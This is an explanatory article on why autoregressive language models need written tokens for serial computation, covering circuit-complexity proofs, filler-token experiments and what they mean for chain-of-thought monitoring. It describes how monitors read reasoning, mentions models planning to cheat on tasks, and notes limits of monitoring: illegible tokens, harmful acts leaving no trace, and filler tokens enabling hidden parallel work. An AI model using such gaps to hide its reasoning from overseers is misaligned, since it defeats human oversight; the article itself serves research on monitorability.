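# Serial computation through tokens, the persistence of autoregressive language models, and chain-of-thought monitoring

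## What does a language model compute when it writes one token after another?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. The model takes in a stretch of text, computes which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the end and starts again with the longer text. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. A model that uses each token it writes as input for the next is called autoregressive, and nearly all the leading models are.

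For each token, a language model's network performs only a fixed number of sequential steps, so a longer calculation has to spread over many tokens, with the intermediate results written out as text. Some researchers argue from this that token-by-token models will be hard to replace and that their written reasoning will stay useful for detecting misbehavior by AI systems.

### Inside one forward pass

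Language models usually use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention determines which earlier positions in the text are relevant to each position and mixes information from their vectors into that position's vector. A feedforward network then does arithmetic on each vector separately. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token.

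The design is built for fast training. Because the training text already exists, the network can be trained to predict every word of a passage at once, with the work spread over many processors. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* credits this parallel training for the growth of models from a few hundred million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to more than a trillion. The advantage disappears when the model writes new text, because a forward pass has to produce each word before the model can predict the one after it.

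### Where information can go

The computation can be pictured as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell holds the vector for one token after one layer. The network computes that vector from cells in the row below, directly underneath and to the left. Information therefore moves up and, through attention, to the right, but within the network it never moves down. A result that first appears in layer 30 can influence higher layers at that token and later ones, but no cell in layer 5 has access to it. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a weakness, because the network's lower layers cannot use the high-level results it has already computed for earlier tokens.

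The token that comes out at the top of one column goes in at the bottom of the next. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes this as the only way information can get from higher layers to lower ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, much less than the vector used to produce it, which contains thousands of numbers.

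Writing tokens can increase the depth of a language model's computation. If the network has L layers, a path through a single pass can include at most L of them. A longer prompt adds positions but no layers. A model that writes T tokens runs T passes one after another, so a path through every written token can include about L × T layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that the content of the tokens matters. A row of dots adds positions, but the dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they carry no result back to the first layer.

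The limit also affects small questions, such as "When was Obama's wife born?" Some layer has to identify Michelle Obama before a higher layer can look up her date of birth. A commenter on the forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* found that models answered such questions poorly unless they wrote down the name first. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* cites a more direct test by Biran and colleagues (2024). When a model worked out the name too late to use it in the remaining layers, they copied the vector from that late layer back into an earlier one, which corrected up to 66% of the failures.

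### Five cups

In serial computation, each step needs the result of the one before, so adding processors doesn't make it faster. Parallel computation splits into parts that many processors can do at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled independently, so ten helpers finish sooner than one. In a hard puzzle, the blanks depend on one another, so most of the helpers have to wait, even if the total work is the same.

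A row of five cups makes a cleaner example. Put cups A to E in places 1 to 5, then swap two of them at a time. The question is how the cups stand after n swaps. Here is n = 4, done the way a model does it when it writes out its working:

| Swap | Arrangement the model writes |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| places 2 and 5 | C A E D B |
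| places 2 and 4 | C D E A B |

The model can write each line using only the line above it and one swap. This takes little computation, and the amount per line is almost the same whether the list has four swaps or four thousand. Once the model has written an arrangement, those tokens become input at the bottom of the grid, and the next step starts from them.

If the model must give the last line immediately, without writing out the working, it has to compute the effect of all four swaps within one forward pass. This is difficult because each step depends on the one before. Cup A, for example, moves from place 1 to 3, then to 5, 2 and 4, and whether a given swap moves it depends on where the previous one left it. If each layer handled one swap, a network with 60 layers could track 60 swaps but not 61.

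It can do better than that, because it can merge two swaps into one rule without knowing the order of the cups. "Swap 1 and 3, then 3 and 5" moves the cup in place 1 to 5, the cup in 3 to 1, and the cup in 5 to 3. At the same time, another part of the network can merge the last two swaps (2 goes to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2). A second round merges the two rules into one, which sends 1 to 4, 2 to 5, 3 to 1, 4 to 2 and 5 to 3. Applying this rule to A B C D E gives C D E A B, as in the table.

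Four swaps took two rounds, eight take three, and n swaps take about log₂ n, so 1,000 swaps need about ten. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that transformers can follow such a tree if their number of layers grows with log n. Trained networks seem to learn this method on their own. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) trained small models on lists of 100 shuffles, then overwrote parts of their internal vectors to see which parts the answer depended on. Some networks showed the pattern of the tree. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is easy to do in parallel, and used something like the tree for the rest. The paper reports no evidence that the networks simulated the shuffles step by step internally.

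A model can therefore answer at once only up to some list length, because the depth required grows slowly with n while the number of layers is fixed. He and colleagues measured where small transformers fail, using lists in which every item is one of 60 ways to reorder five things. Without written steps, a two-layer network kept track up to about the 8th item, a four-layer network up to about the 30th, and an eight-layer network up to about the 110th. That is well over one item per layer, which is consistent with the networks merging items in groups. Networks trained to write the running result after every item were right at every length tried, up to 128.

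When the networks wrote the running result only after every few items, accuracy fell to chance. This was probably a failure of training rather than a limit on what the networks can compute, since a four-layer network that can track 30 items in one pass should be able to track two.

The same caution applies to large models. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, two shuffles of five items. The model got 3 of 100 right when it had to answer immediately and 96 of 100 when it wrote out steps. A network that size has enough layers to handle two shuffles. When it answered immediately, it mostly repeated the latest shuffle, so it seems to have failed because it never learned the skill, even though written steps helped enormously.

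Lee also gave current models a version of the cups task in which five people swap rooms. At 1,000 swaps, three of ten models solved all five test documents by reasoning alone. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is around 30 tokens per swap, about what one would expect if the model wrote down where everyone was after each swap. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 24 tokens per swap on the short lists and under 16 on the longest, so it presumably kept a shorter record or processed several swaps at a time.

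The problem in the toy example of swapping cups is common. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the same problem arises in tracking chess pieces from a list of moves, following variables through a computer program and keeping up with who has what in a story. Some kinds of state tracking are easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) sorts them into four levels by what a program does to its variables. If the program only sets a variable to fixed values, a network can look up the last setting. Swapping variables belongs to the hardest level, since every earlier line may affect the result.

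For some tasks, nobody knows a tree like the one for the cups. Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a grid of cells in which eight simple rules determine each row from the row above. As far as anyone knows, finding row 1,000 requires working through the rows before it. Liu and colleagues call a task "inherently serial" only if it is like Rule 110, so they count the cups, which take log₂ n rounds, as parallel. In the paper by He and colleagues, the same phrase covers any task that needs more than a fixed number of rounds, including the cups. Both kinds of task eventually need more rounds than a fixed stack of layers can provide, but tasks like Rule 110 reach that point at much smaller sizes.

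### Chains of thought and who reads them

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes on the way to its answer. At first, users got models to write one by prompting. In 2022, a team at Google showed that language models could solve problems that had seemed too hard for them if the user asked for a step-by-step solution. The models had learned from human writing, which contains many worked solutions, and the request led them to write more text of that kind.

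Newer "reasoning models" write a chain of thought without being asked because they were trained with reinforcement learning. In outline, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the final answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make the token sequences that led to good answers more likely. In the simplest form of this method, nobody grades the chain, so it changes only because some ways of writing it lead to right answers more often. When a chain comes from prompting alone, it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes. A chain trained this way is under less of that pressure, so it may contain things that a polished answer would leave out, such as a plan to cheat on the task.

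This is why people want to read the chain of thought. In CoT monitoring, a person or a second model reads it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor that flags suspicious cases so that the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

### The argument as three claims

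The case that serial computation will keep AI systems readable runs together three claims, which need separate evidence.

Writing intermediate results lets a transformer do more serial computation, so it can solve problems that it cannot solve in one pass. The grid makes this plausible, and there are proofs of it, including one by Li, Liu and colleagues in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. These proofs show that some transformer can solve such problems, but they are not evidence that training will produce one that does.

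This need for serial computation favours autoregressive models. If much of the work people want from AI takes long serial calculation, then designs that produce a whole text in a few parallel rounds should fall behind. But Liu and colleagues list two other sources of depth, which are recurrent networks (which pass an internal state from each token to the next) and running the same layers repeatedly. Neither has to put its intermediate results into words. The case for autoregressive models therefore depends on practical matters, such as the cost of training each design, at least as much as on the theory.

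If a long calculation has to pass through tokens, some trace of it must be in the text, which helps keep the model's reasoning readable. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the usual reason for expecting people to understand that trace, which is that models learn from human writing, so their tokens should mean roughly what they mean to us. They add that heavier reinforcement learning could make this less true. The architecture requires only that the tokens carry the information needed for the next step, not that they be in plain English. A harmful act that takes little calculation may also leave no trace in the text.

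## What has been proved about the extra power that intermediate tokens give?

The proofs treat a forward pass as a Boolean circuit. A circuit passes a fixed number of input bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its only input. The wires form no loops. The number of gates is the circuit's size, and the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output is its depth. Depth measures serial computation because, even with a separate processor for every gate, computing the result takes as many steps as the circuit is deep.

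Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a task such as checking whether the number of 1s is odd needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists study how quickly the circuits' size and depth grow with n. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

### Five classes of problems

| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
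| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, whose AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs | Adding two n-digit numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two n-digit numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows with log n and whose gates have at most two inputs | The five cups |
| L | A program that can reread its input but has only about log n bits of working memory | In a maze where each room has one exit, does the path from room A reach room B? |
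| P | A program whose running time is polynomial | Working out what a given circuit outputs |

Majority gates let TC0 circuits compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of n bits are 1, for any k. The number of 1s is odd if, for some odd k, at least k bits are 1 but fewer than k + 1 are, and a circuit can check every k at the same time. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits, which have no majority gates, can't compute parity.

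Each class contains the ones above it in the table, provided that the circuits for different lengths come from one recipe. Mathematicians have proved a real increase at only one of the four steps down the table, the step from AC0 to TC0. Nearly everyone in the field expects TC0 to be smaller than NC1, and therefore smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

### A forward pass is a shallow circuit

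A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0, assuming logarithmic precision. This means that each number inside the network has about log n bits, just enough to represent a position in the text or a sum over all positions. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this result in earlier work and build on it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

This is because a layer multiplies numbers, adds them up across positions, divides, and applies a few fixed functions. TC0 circuits can do all of this with numbers of that length, including adding n of them at once. So one layer becomes a circuit of some constant depth d, and 60 layers become a circuit of depth 60d, however long the prompt is. The argument applies only if the number of layers stays the same as the input grows, so it doesn't cover a looped transformer that runs its layers more often on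 longer inputs.

Li and colleagues point out a gap in the earlier proofs, which add up numbers exactly and round only at the end. Actual computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Li and colleagues show that the TC0 bound still holds under this rounding for fixed-point numbers, but they leave the question open for floating-point numbers at logarithmic precision.

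They also prove a tighter bound for constant precision, a realistic assumption because actual networks store each number in 16 or 32 bits, however long the input is. Under that assumption, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0. The hard part is showing that a long sum with rounding needs no majority gates. At constant precision, the running total can take only a limited number of values, and each new term moves it from one value to another. To keep track of odd and even, some term would have to swap two values, sending a to b and b to a. Rounded addition can't do that because it preserves order. If one total is at least as large as another, it still is after adding the same term to both. A constant-precision transformer therefore cannot compute parity in one pass once the input is long enough.

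### What the number of tokens buys

Merrill and Sabharwal treat the length of the chain as a function t(n) of the input length n, and prove lower and upper bounds on what a transformer can solve with it. With t(n) tokens, a transformer can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in t(n) steps. Any problem it can solve with t(n) tokens can also be solved by a machine with about t(n) + log n bits of memory, and by one with a running time of about t(n)² + n².

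A Turing machine is the standard simple model of a computer. Its head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. In the proof, each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. To take the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head. It adds up all the moves so far to find where the head is, looks back for the last time the head was there and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there.

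Attention computes averages, not sums, so if the tape head is at place x, the network gets x/i at token i and x/j at a later token j. These values differ even though the place is the same, so the network can't match them directly. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call a layer-norm hash. The network forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescales it to length 1, which cancels the i. Two such vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 if they stand for the same place, and less if they don't, so attention can find the match.

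The extra power depends on how many tokens the model writes. With about log n tokens, the model stays within L. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no problem for which so few tokens would help, and Li and colleagues show that in their setting there isn't one. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are 2ᵀ possible chains of T tokens. A circuit can contain a separate part for each chain, check in parallel whether every token is the one the model would have written at that point, and take the answer from the one chain that passes. If T is log₂ n, this takes only n parts, so the circuit's size stays polynomial and its depth constant. A chain of 20 tokens would need about a million parts, but for a chain of 1,000 tokens the number of parts has 302 digits, which is far too many for this method to be useful.

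A transformer that generates a number of tokens proportional to n can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states. The cups are an example with 120 states, one for each arrangement. About n² tokens are enough to decide whether a network of one-way streets has a route from A to B. If the number of tokens can be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which include solving systems of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

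The constructions assume a slightly idealised network. Its attention gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest, a token cannot attend to itself, and each layer can normalise part of a vector instead of the whole. The upper limits hold with or without these assumptions.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues get a similar result more directly. They prove that a transformer with constant depth and precision can simulate any circuit of size T by writing T tokens, one per gate.

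A transformer adds a vector to each token to mark its position. In this construction, the vector also contains the next gate's type and the positions of its inputs. At each step, attention copies the input values from those positions, the feedforward network applies the gate, and the model writes the resulting 0 or 1 as the next token.

Take a circuit that tests whether exactly one of two bits is 1. It needs four gates. With the inputs 1 and 0, the simulation goes like this:

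| Position | Token | Instructions for the next gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (input) | |
| 2 | 0 (input) | position 1 OR position 2 |
| 3 | 1 | position 1 AND position 2 |
| 4 | 0 | NOT position 4 |
| 5 | 1 | position 3 AND position 5 |
| 6 | 1 (answer) | |

The longest path in this circuit goes through three gates, but the network never has to compute more than one gate in a pass, because each value it writes is available from the first layer of the next pass. The same few layers could evaluate a circuit a million gates deep.

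A program that runs for T steps can be converted into a circuit of about T log T gates, so this covers everything in P. It also covers some problems outside P, because the position vectors contain the circuit's wiring diagram and can be different for every input length. The resulting class, P/poly, allows a separate program for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same network for all lengths, so their result gives P.

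The chain in the table is 1, 0, 1, 1. It contains all the information needed for the next step, but no one could follow it without the wiring diagram, which is inside the network. He et al. note that their theorems don't require a readable chain either.

### The five cups as a formal problem

Theorists call the cup problem the word problem of S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five things. The task is to decide whether n reorderings, applied one after another, put everything back where it started. Allowing only swaps makes the problem no easier, since a few swaps in a row can produce any reordering.

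David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is NC1-complete, meaning that constant-depth circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into a question about cups. The translation makes the cups behave like an AND gate. To test whether conditions X and Y both hold, we choose two reorderings, g and h, such that g then h gives a different result from h then g. We apply g if X holds, apply h if Y holds, undo g if X holds, and finally undo h if Y holds. The moves cancel and the cups return to their starting places unless both conditions hold, in which case the cups end up in a different order.

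This sequence of moves can then replace g or h in a larger test. Each level of nesting makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes about n² moves, which is polynomial. The method fails with only four cups, because after a few levels of nesting the moves cancel regardless of the conditions, and the four-cup problem is in TC0.

If one forward pass could track five cups through lists of moves of every length, TC0 would equal NC1. With intermediate tokens, a model can do this by writing the arrangement after each move, so the number of tokens it needs grows only linearly with the length of the list.

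The theorem is about lists that grow without limit, but the merging method from the previous section needs only about 20 rounds for a million swaps. If each round takes three or four layers, a network with 80 layers is deep enough for any list that fits in a context of a million tokens. The theoretical limit may therefore hardly matter in practice for the cups, provided that the network learns the method in training. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for working out the output of a deep circuit. That problem is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in P.

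### Strictly more powerful?

Both papers conclude that intermediate tokens make transformers strictly more powerful. At logarithmic precision, this conclusion depends on a conjecture. A transformer can track the cups if it writes linearly many tokens, but the claim that it cannot do so in one pass holds only if TC0 differs from NC1. With polynomially many tokens, the extra power follows from the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P. If TC0 equaled P, each problem in P would have a fixed-depth transformer, possibly very wide, that solved it without intermediate tokens.

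At constant precision, a chain of thought lets a transformer solve a problem that it cannot solve in one pass, and the proof does not depend on any conjecture. One pass can compute only functions in AC0, and parity is outside AC0. But a two-state finite automaton can compute parity, and Li and colleagues' construction simulates any finite automaton at constant precision with linearly many tokens. The result holds even if the transformer without a chain is polynomially wider.

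Tracking the five cups is outside AC0 for the same reason. If every 1 in a string of bits means "swap the cups in places 1 and 2" and every 0 means "do nothing", the cups end up where they started exactly when the number of 1s is even. Anything that can track the cups can therefore also compute parity.

The unconditional result supports the argument about serial computation less than it first appears to, because parity is a counting problem that a circuit with majority gates solves in a few steps. The proof shows that a constant-precision network can't count well in one pass. The stronger claim, that tokens supply serial depth which no amount of parallel counting could replace, still depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1 or P.

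No one knows whether someone will prove that soon. Researchers have had exponential lower bounds on the size of AC0 circuits for decades, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (October 2026) improves on them. They have struggled to prove such bounds for stronger circuits. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls the proof a major result but writes that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Nine days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote that he expects no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by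 man or machine. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, has come to the opposite view and feels that such a proof "is not far".

Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle whether TC0 is smaller than P, and that is the question that matters for chains of thought. It would put some problems outside TC0, but those problems would be outside P too, so a chain of polynomial length couldn't solve them either. If AI systems keep proving lower bounds at the pace of November 2026, though, the conjecture that TC0 ≠ P may not stay open for long.

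### Why dots add width but no depth

Dots carry no results back to the first layer, so a model that writes a thousand of them before it answers gains no circuit depth from the extra passes. Because the tokens are known in advance, a user could put all the dots into the prompt and get the same answer from a single pass through a wider circuit. As long as the number of dots is polynomial in n, the whole computation stays in TC0.

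He and colleagues turn this into a theorem about accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. They then replace a model's written chain with tokens that don't depend on the chain's content, such as dots or a restatement of the question, and prove that no transformer's accuracy can then exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

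The older results concern the worst case. If a problem is outside TC0, every shallow circuit fails on some inputs, but these could be so rare that a model answering at once would almost never encounter one. He and colleagues therefore look for tasks where the ceiling on such a model's average accuracy is low. One is the shuffling task with 60 reorderings of five things, where the ceiling for long lists is about 1 in 60, no better than guessing. At logarithmic precision, this result again requires the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

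A second theorem shows that if a model scores well above the ceiling, no shallow circuit can produce chains like the ones it writes, even approximately, so the tokens in those chains have to build on one another. The statistical distance between the circuit's chains and the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be at least as large as the gap between the model's accuracy and the ceiling. For example, if a model scores 95% on a task with a ceiling of 20%, its chains must be at a distance of at least 0.75 from anything a shallow circuit could write.

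Dots can still help, because extra positions give the network more room to work in parallel. This can be useful for a task like finding out whether any three numbers in a long list add up to zero, where the many triples can be checked independently. Li and colleagues prove that when the number of tokens is any fixed power of n, wide networks with polynomially long vectors can solve problems that narrow networks with vectors of length about log n cannot. A narrow network might therefore gain from dots on a task that is already in TC0, so experiments in which padding improves accuracy don't contradict the theory.

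Padding doesn't seem to help much with parity. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on this task and found that padding with dots helped far less than writing out intermediate results, even when there were many more dots than input bits.

### How many tokens does a task need?

If a model could solve hard problems with a tenth of the tokens, a monitor would have much less to read. So it would be useful to know the minimum number of tokens each task requires, but *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds on this number exist.

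The argument about 2ᵀ possible chains gives a lower bound on chain length. Since chains of about log n tokens add no power, any problem outside TC0 needs a chain that grows faster than log n. This bound is very weak, because log₂ n is only about 20 for an input of a million tokens.

Another theorem by Li and colleagues helps explain why stronger results are hard to get. At logarithmic precision and with wide enough vectors, writing T tokens is exactly as powerful as a circuit with T + 1 gates, where each gate can do anything that a TC0 circuit can. Proving that a problem needs even one token would therefore mean proving that it is outside TC0, which nobody has done for any problem in P. Lower bounds are hard to prove even for circuits with ordinary gates. The first one to grow faster than n came only in November 2026, in an OpenAI model's paper on matrix multiplication. It applies to deciding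 whether all the items in a list are different, and *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) gives the bound as n times a power of log n. A single forward pass over the list may already use that many gates, so the result gives no useful minimum for the number of tokens.

Amiri and colleagues study a weaker kind of transformer, in which each attention head attends only to the earlier position with the highest score, whereas an ordinary head can combine information from many positions. They prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that this hard-attention model needs a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the input length to compute parity.

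The proof fixes some input bits to draw the attention heads away from the others. Amiri and colleagues show that one can fix a fraction of the bits so that every vector in the network depends on at most a constant number of the remaining ones. Each token in the chain can then be fixed by fixing the limited number of bits it depends on. If the chain is much shorter than the input, one can fix every token in it, and therefore the answer, while most of the input is still free to vary. But the parity of a string isn't determined until every bit is fixed, so a chain that computes parity can't be much shorter than the input.

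The method doesn't apply to every function that depends on all its inputs. For example, it doesn't apply to checking whether all bits are 1, because fixing one bit at 0 determines the answer. A single attention head can do this task without a chain of thought by looking for a 0.

Similar bounds hold for multiplying numbers, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. In each case, there is an explicit chain whose length is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. For finite automata, a hard-attention transformer either needs no chain or needs one whose length grows in proportion to the input's length.

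It is debatable how much this tells us about ordinary transformers. Their attention can average over all positions, which lets them count, and researchers have hand-built transformers that compute parity in one pass. Amiri and colleagues defend their model on the grounds that heads in trained language models often focus on a few positions. They also found some support in experiments, where they trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that gave the running parity only after every k-th bit. Training succeeded up to a k of about 3, so the chain could be about a third as long as the input but not much shorter. Two reasoning models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the input.

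### What a network can express and what training finds

Parity is in TC0, but ordinary transformers fail to learn it on long inputs unless they can write down intermediate results. A lack of depth therefore can't be the obstacle for this task.

Amiri and colleagues attribute it to sensitivity, following an earlier paper by Hahn and Rofin. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity for N bits is N. For checking whether all N bits are 1, the average is N/2ᴺ⁻¹, or about 0.02 for ten bits, because most inputs contain several 0s, so flipping one bit doesn't change the answer.

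Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer can represent a function with high sensitivity, such as parity, only at a sharp minimum of the training loss. A small change to any of the parameters there ruins the result, and gradient descent rarely finds such a minimum. Writing the running parity after each bit removes this difficulty, because each new token then depends on only the previous parity and the next bit. The network only has to learn one simple rule and apply it repeatedly.

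Multiplication and the median are also in TC0 and highly sensitive, so the same explanation probably applies to them. Written steps can therefore help either because the network lacks the depth to answer at once or because it has the depth but training doesn't find the solution, depending on the task. Li and colleagues tried to rule out one version of the second explanation by giving networks the running results as extra training targets without letting them write the results down. The networks still didn't learn the shuffling task.

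If training is the obstacle, a better training method could let future models with the same architecture do without written steps. But no training method could remove the need for them on a P-complete task with long enough inputs, assuming that TC0 is smaller than P.

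## How much do real models gain from written reasoning, and how much can they do without it?

### Small networks trained from scratch

The proofs concern what a transformer could do with the right parameters. Li and colleagues also ran experiments to see what transformers learn. They trained networks of different depths on four tasks, generating new random examples at every training step so no network could succeed by memorising answers.

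They expected three of the tasks to be serial. The first was combining shuffles of five things, like the cups. The second was iterated squaring, in which the network repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Starting from 2 with the prime 11, this gives 4, 5, 3 and 9. The third was computing the output of a random Boolean circuit. For comparison, they added an easy parallel task, summing a list of numbers and giving the remainder after division by 7.

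On the shuffles, networks that had to answer at once usually scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Networks that wrote out every intermediate result could solve all three serial tasks with more than a few layers, and one layer was enough for iterated squaring. Writing helped the shallowest networks most, as the theory predicts. On the sums, shallow networks could handle lists of moderate length without writing anything, and written steps helped mainly on long lists.

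Li and colleagues scored the networks with written steps by giving each one the correct chain so far and checking whether it predicted every next token. This test is slightly artificial because the networks never had to continue from their own mistakes.

Iterated squaring is also less serial than it looks. Cryptographers believe it has no parallel shortcut when the divisor is the product of two large primes unknown to the solver, but Li and colleagues used a known prime below 1,000, and they acknowledge that this doesn't meet the conditions. With a known prime p, the solver can skip most of the squarings by first reducing the exponent 2ⁿ to its remainder after division by p − 1, which takes about log₂ n rounds. The networks' difficulty with this task may therefore be partly a failure of training, as it is with parity.

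### What writing adds in large models

Commercial models also gain a lot from written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. The model solved 45% of them when it had to answer immediately and 91% with 12,000 reasoning tokens.

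He assembled this set because better-known ones had become useless for the purpose. Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of their problems right without any reasoning, and it did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

The gap can be even wider when every step is easy but depends on the one before, as in the shuffling test that Qwen3.8-27B almost always failed without written steps. *LongCoT* tests the strongest models on 2,500 problems of this kind in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. The problems are short to state and each step is manageable, but a full solution takes tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens.

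When reasoning models were new, the value of very long reasoning was less certain outside mathematics. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine models on mathematics, science questions, calendar planning, navigation, spatial reasoning and NP-hard problems, and found that working in steps could help with all of them.

Written reasoning can't improve a model's accuracy on tasks it already gets right in one pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 100% on a set of arithmetic problems and 99% on a small test of physical intuition without writing anything first, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026).

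The range of such tasks is growing. Early reasoning models stood out on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that reasoning training made OpenAI's o1 far better on this benchmark than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without much more training compute. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, answers 89% of the questions correctly with no written reasoning.

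### Filler tokens and hidden parallel work

Writing out its reasoning gives a model a place to store results and more positions at which to compute. Experiments with filler tokens separate these two benefits by putting a row of dots or numbers before the model's answer. The filler gives the model room for parallel work but, as the previous section explained, no extra depth.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained four-layer transformers on a version of the three-number problem. The task is to decide whether any three items in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every place, ignoring the tens. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. With 12 items of three digits each, a network that answered immediately got 66% right, which is close to chance on this data. A network that had dots before the answer got 100%,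 even though it trained for a fifth as long.

The dots can help because the network can add a different pair of items at each one. The next layer looks for a third item that would complete the sum, and the final position checks whether any dot found one. No pair depends on another, so the network can handle them all at the same time.

To check that the computation happened at the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained network except for its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the explanation that the network added pairs at the dots, because it had about twice as many dots as pairs.

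This was hard to train networks to do. Those trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71%, no better than networks without dots. The successful networks had also trained on examples that wrote out the pair sums in a fixed order, a procedure they could carry over to the dots. When Pfau and colleagues instead used written examples in which each step depended on earlier results, the networks in eight of nine runs didn't learn to use the dots. Human text contains mostly this kind of reasoning, so the language models of the time seemed unlikely to benefit from filler. Earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no gain from it.

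Later models do benefit from filler text. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each competition problem, and Opus 4.5's score for immediate answers rose from 45% to 51%. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised the score from 47% to 59%. The much older Claude 3 Opus was the first model to show a measurable gain, so the ability had existed for some time before Greenblatt found it.

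The effect varies a lot between models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed no measurable gain on the arithmetic, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32%. But when Greenblatt repeated the problem ten times instead of appending numbers, Gemini 3 Pro rose to 68%.

Another of Pfau and colleagues' tasks suggests why repetition might help. In that task, the last token of the input is the key for decoding everything before it, so the network can't use the key at earlier positions. If the input then appears a second time, with dots in between, the network can process it again using the key. This raised accuracy from 79% to 94%, almost as high as the 95% it reached when it wrote out the decoded items. In an ordinary maths problem, the question often comes at the end too, so a second copy lets the model process the facts after it has read the question.

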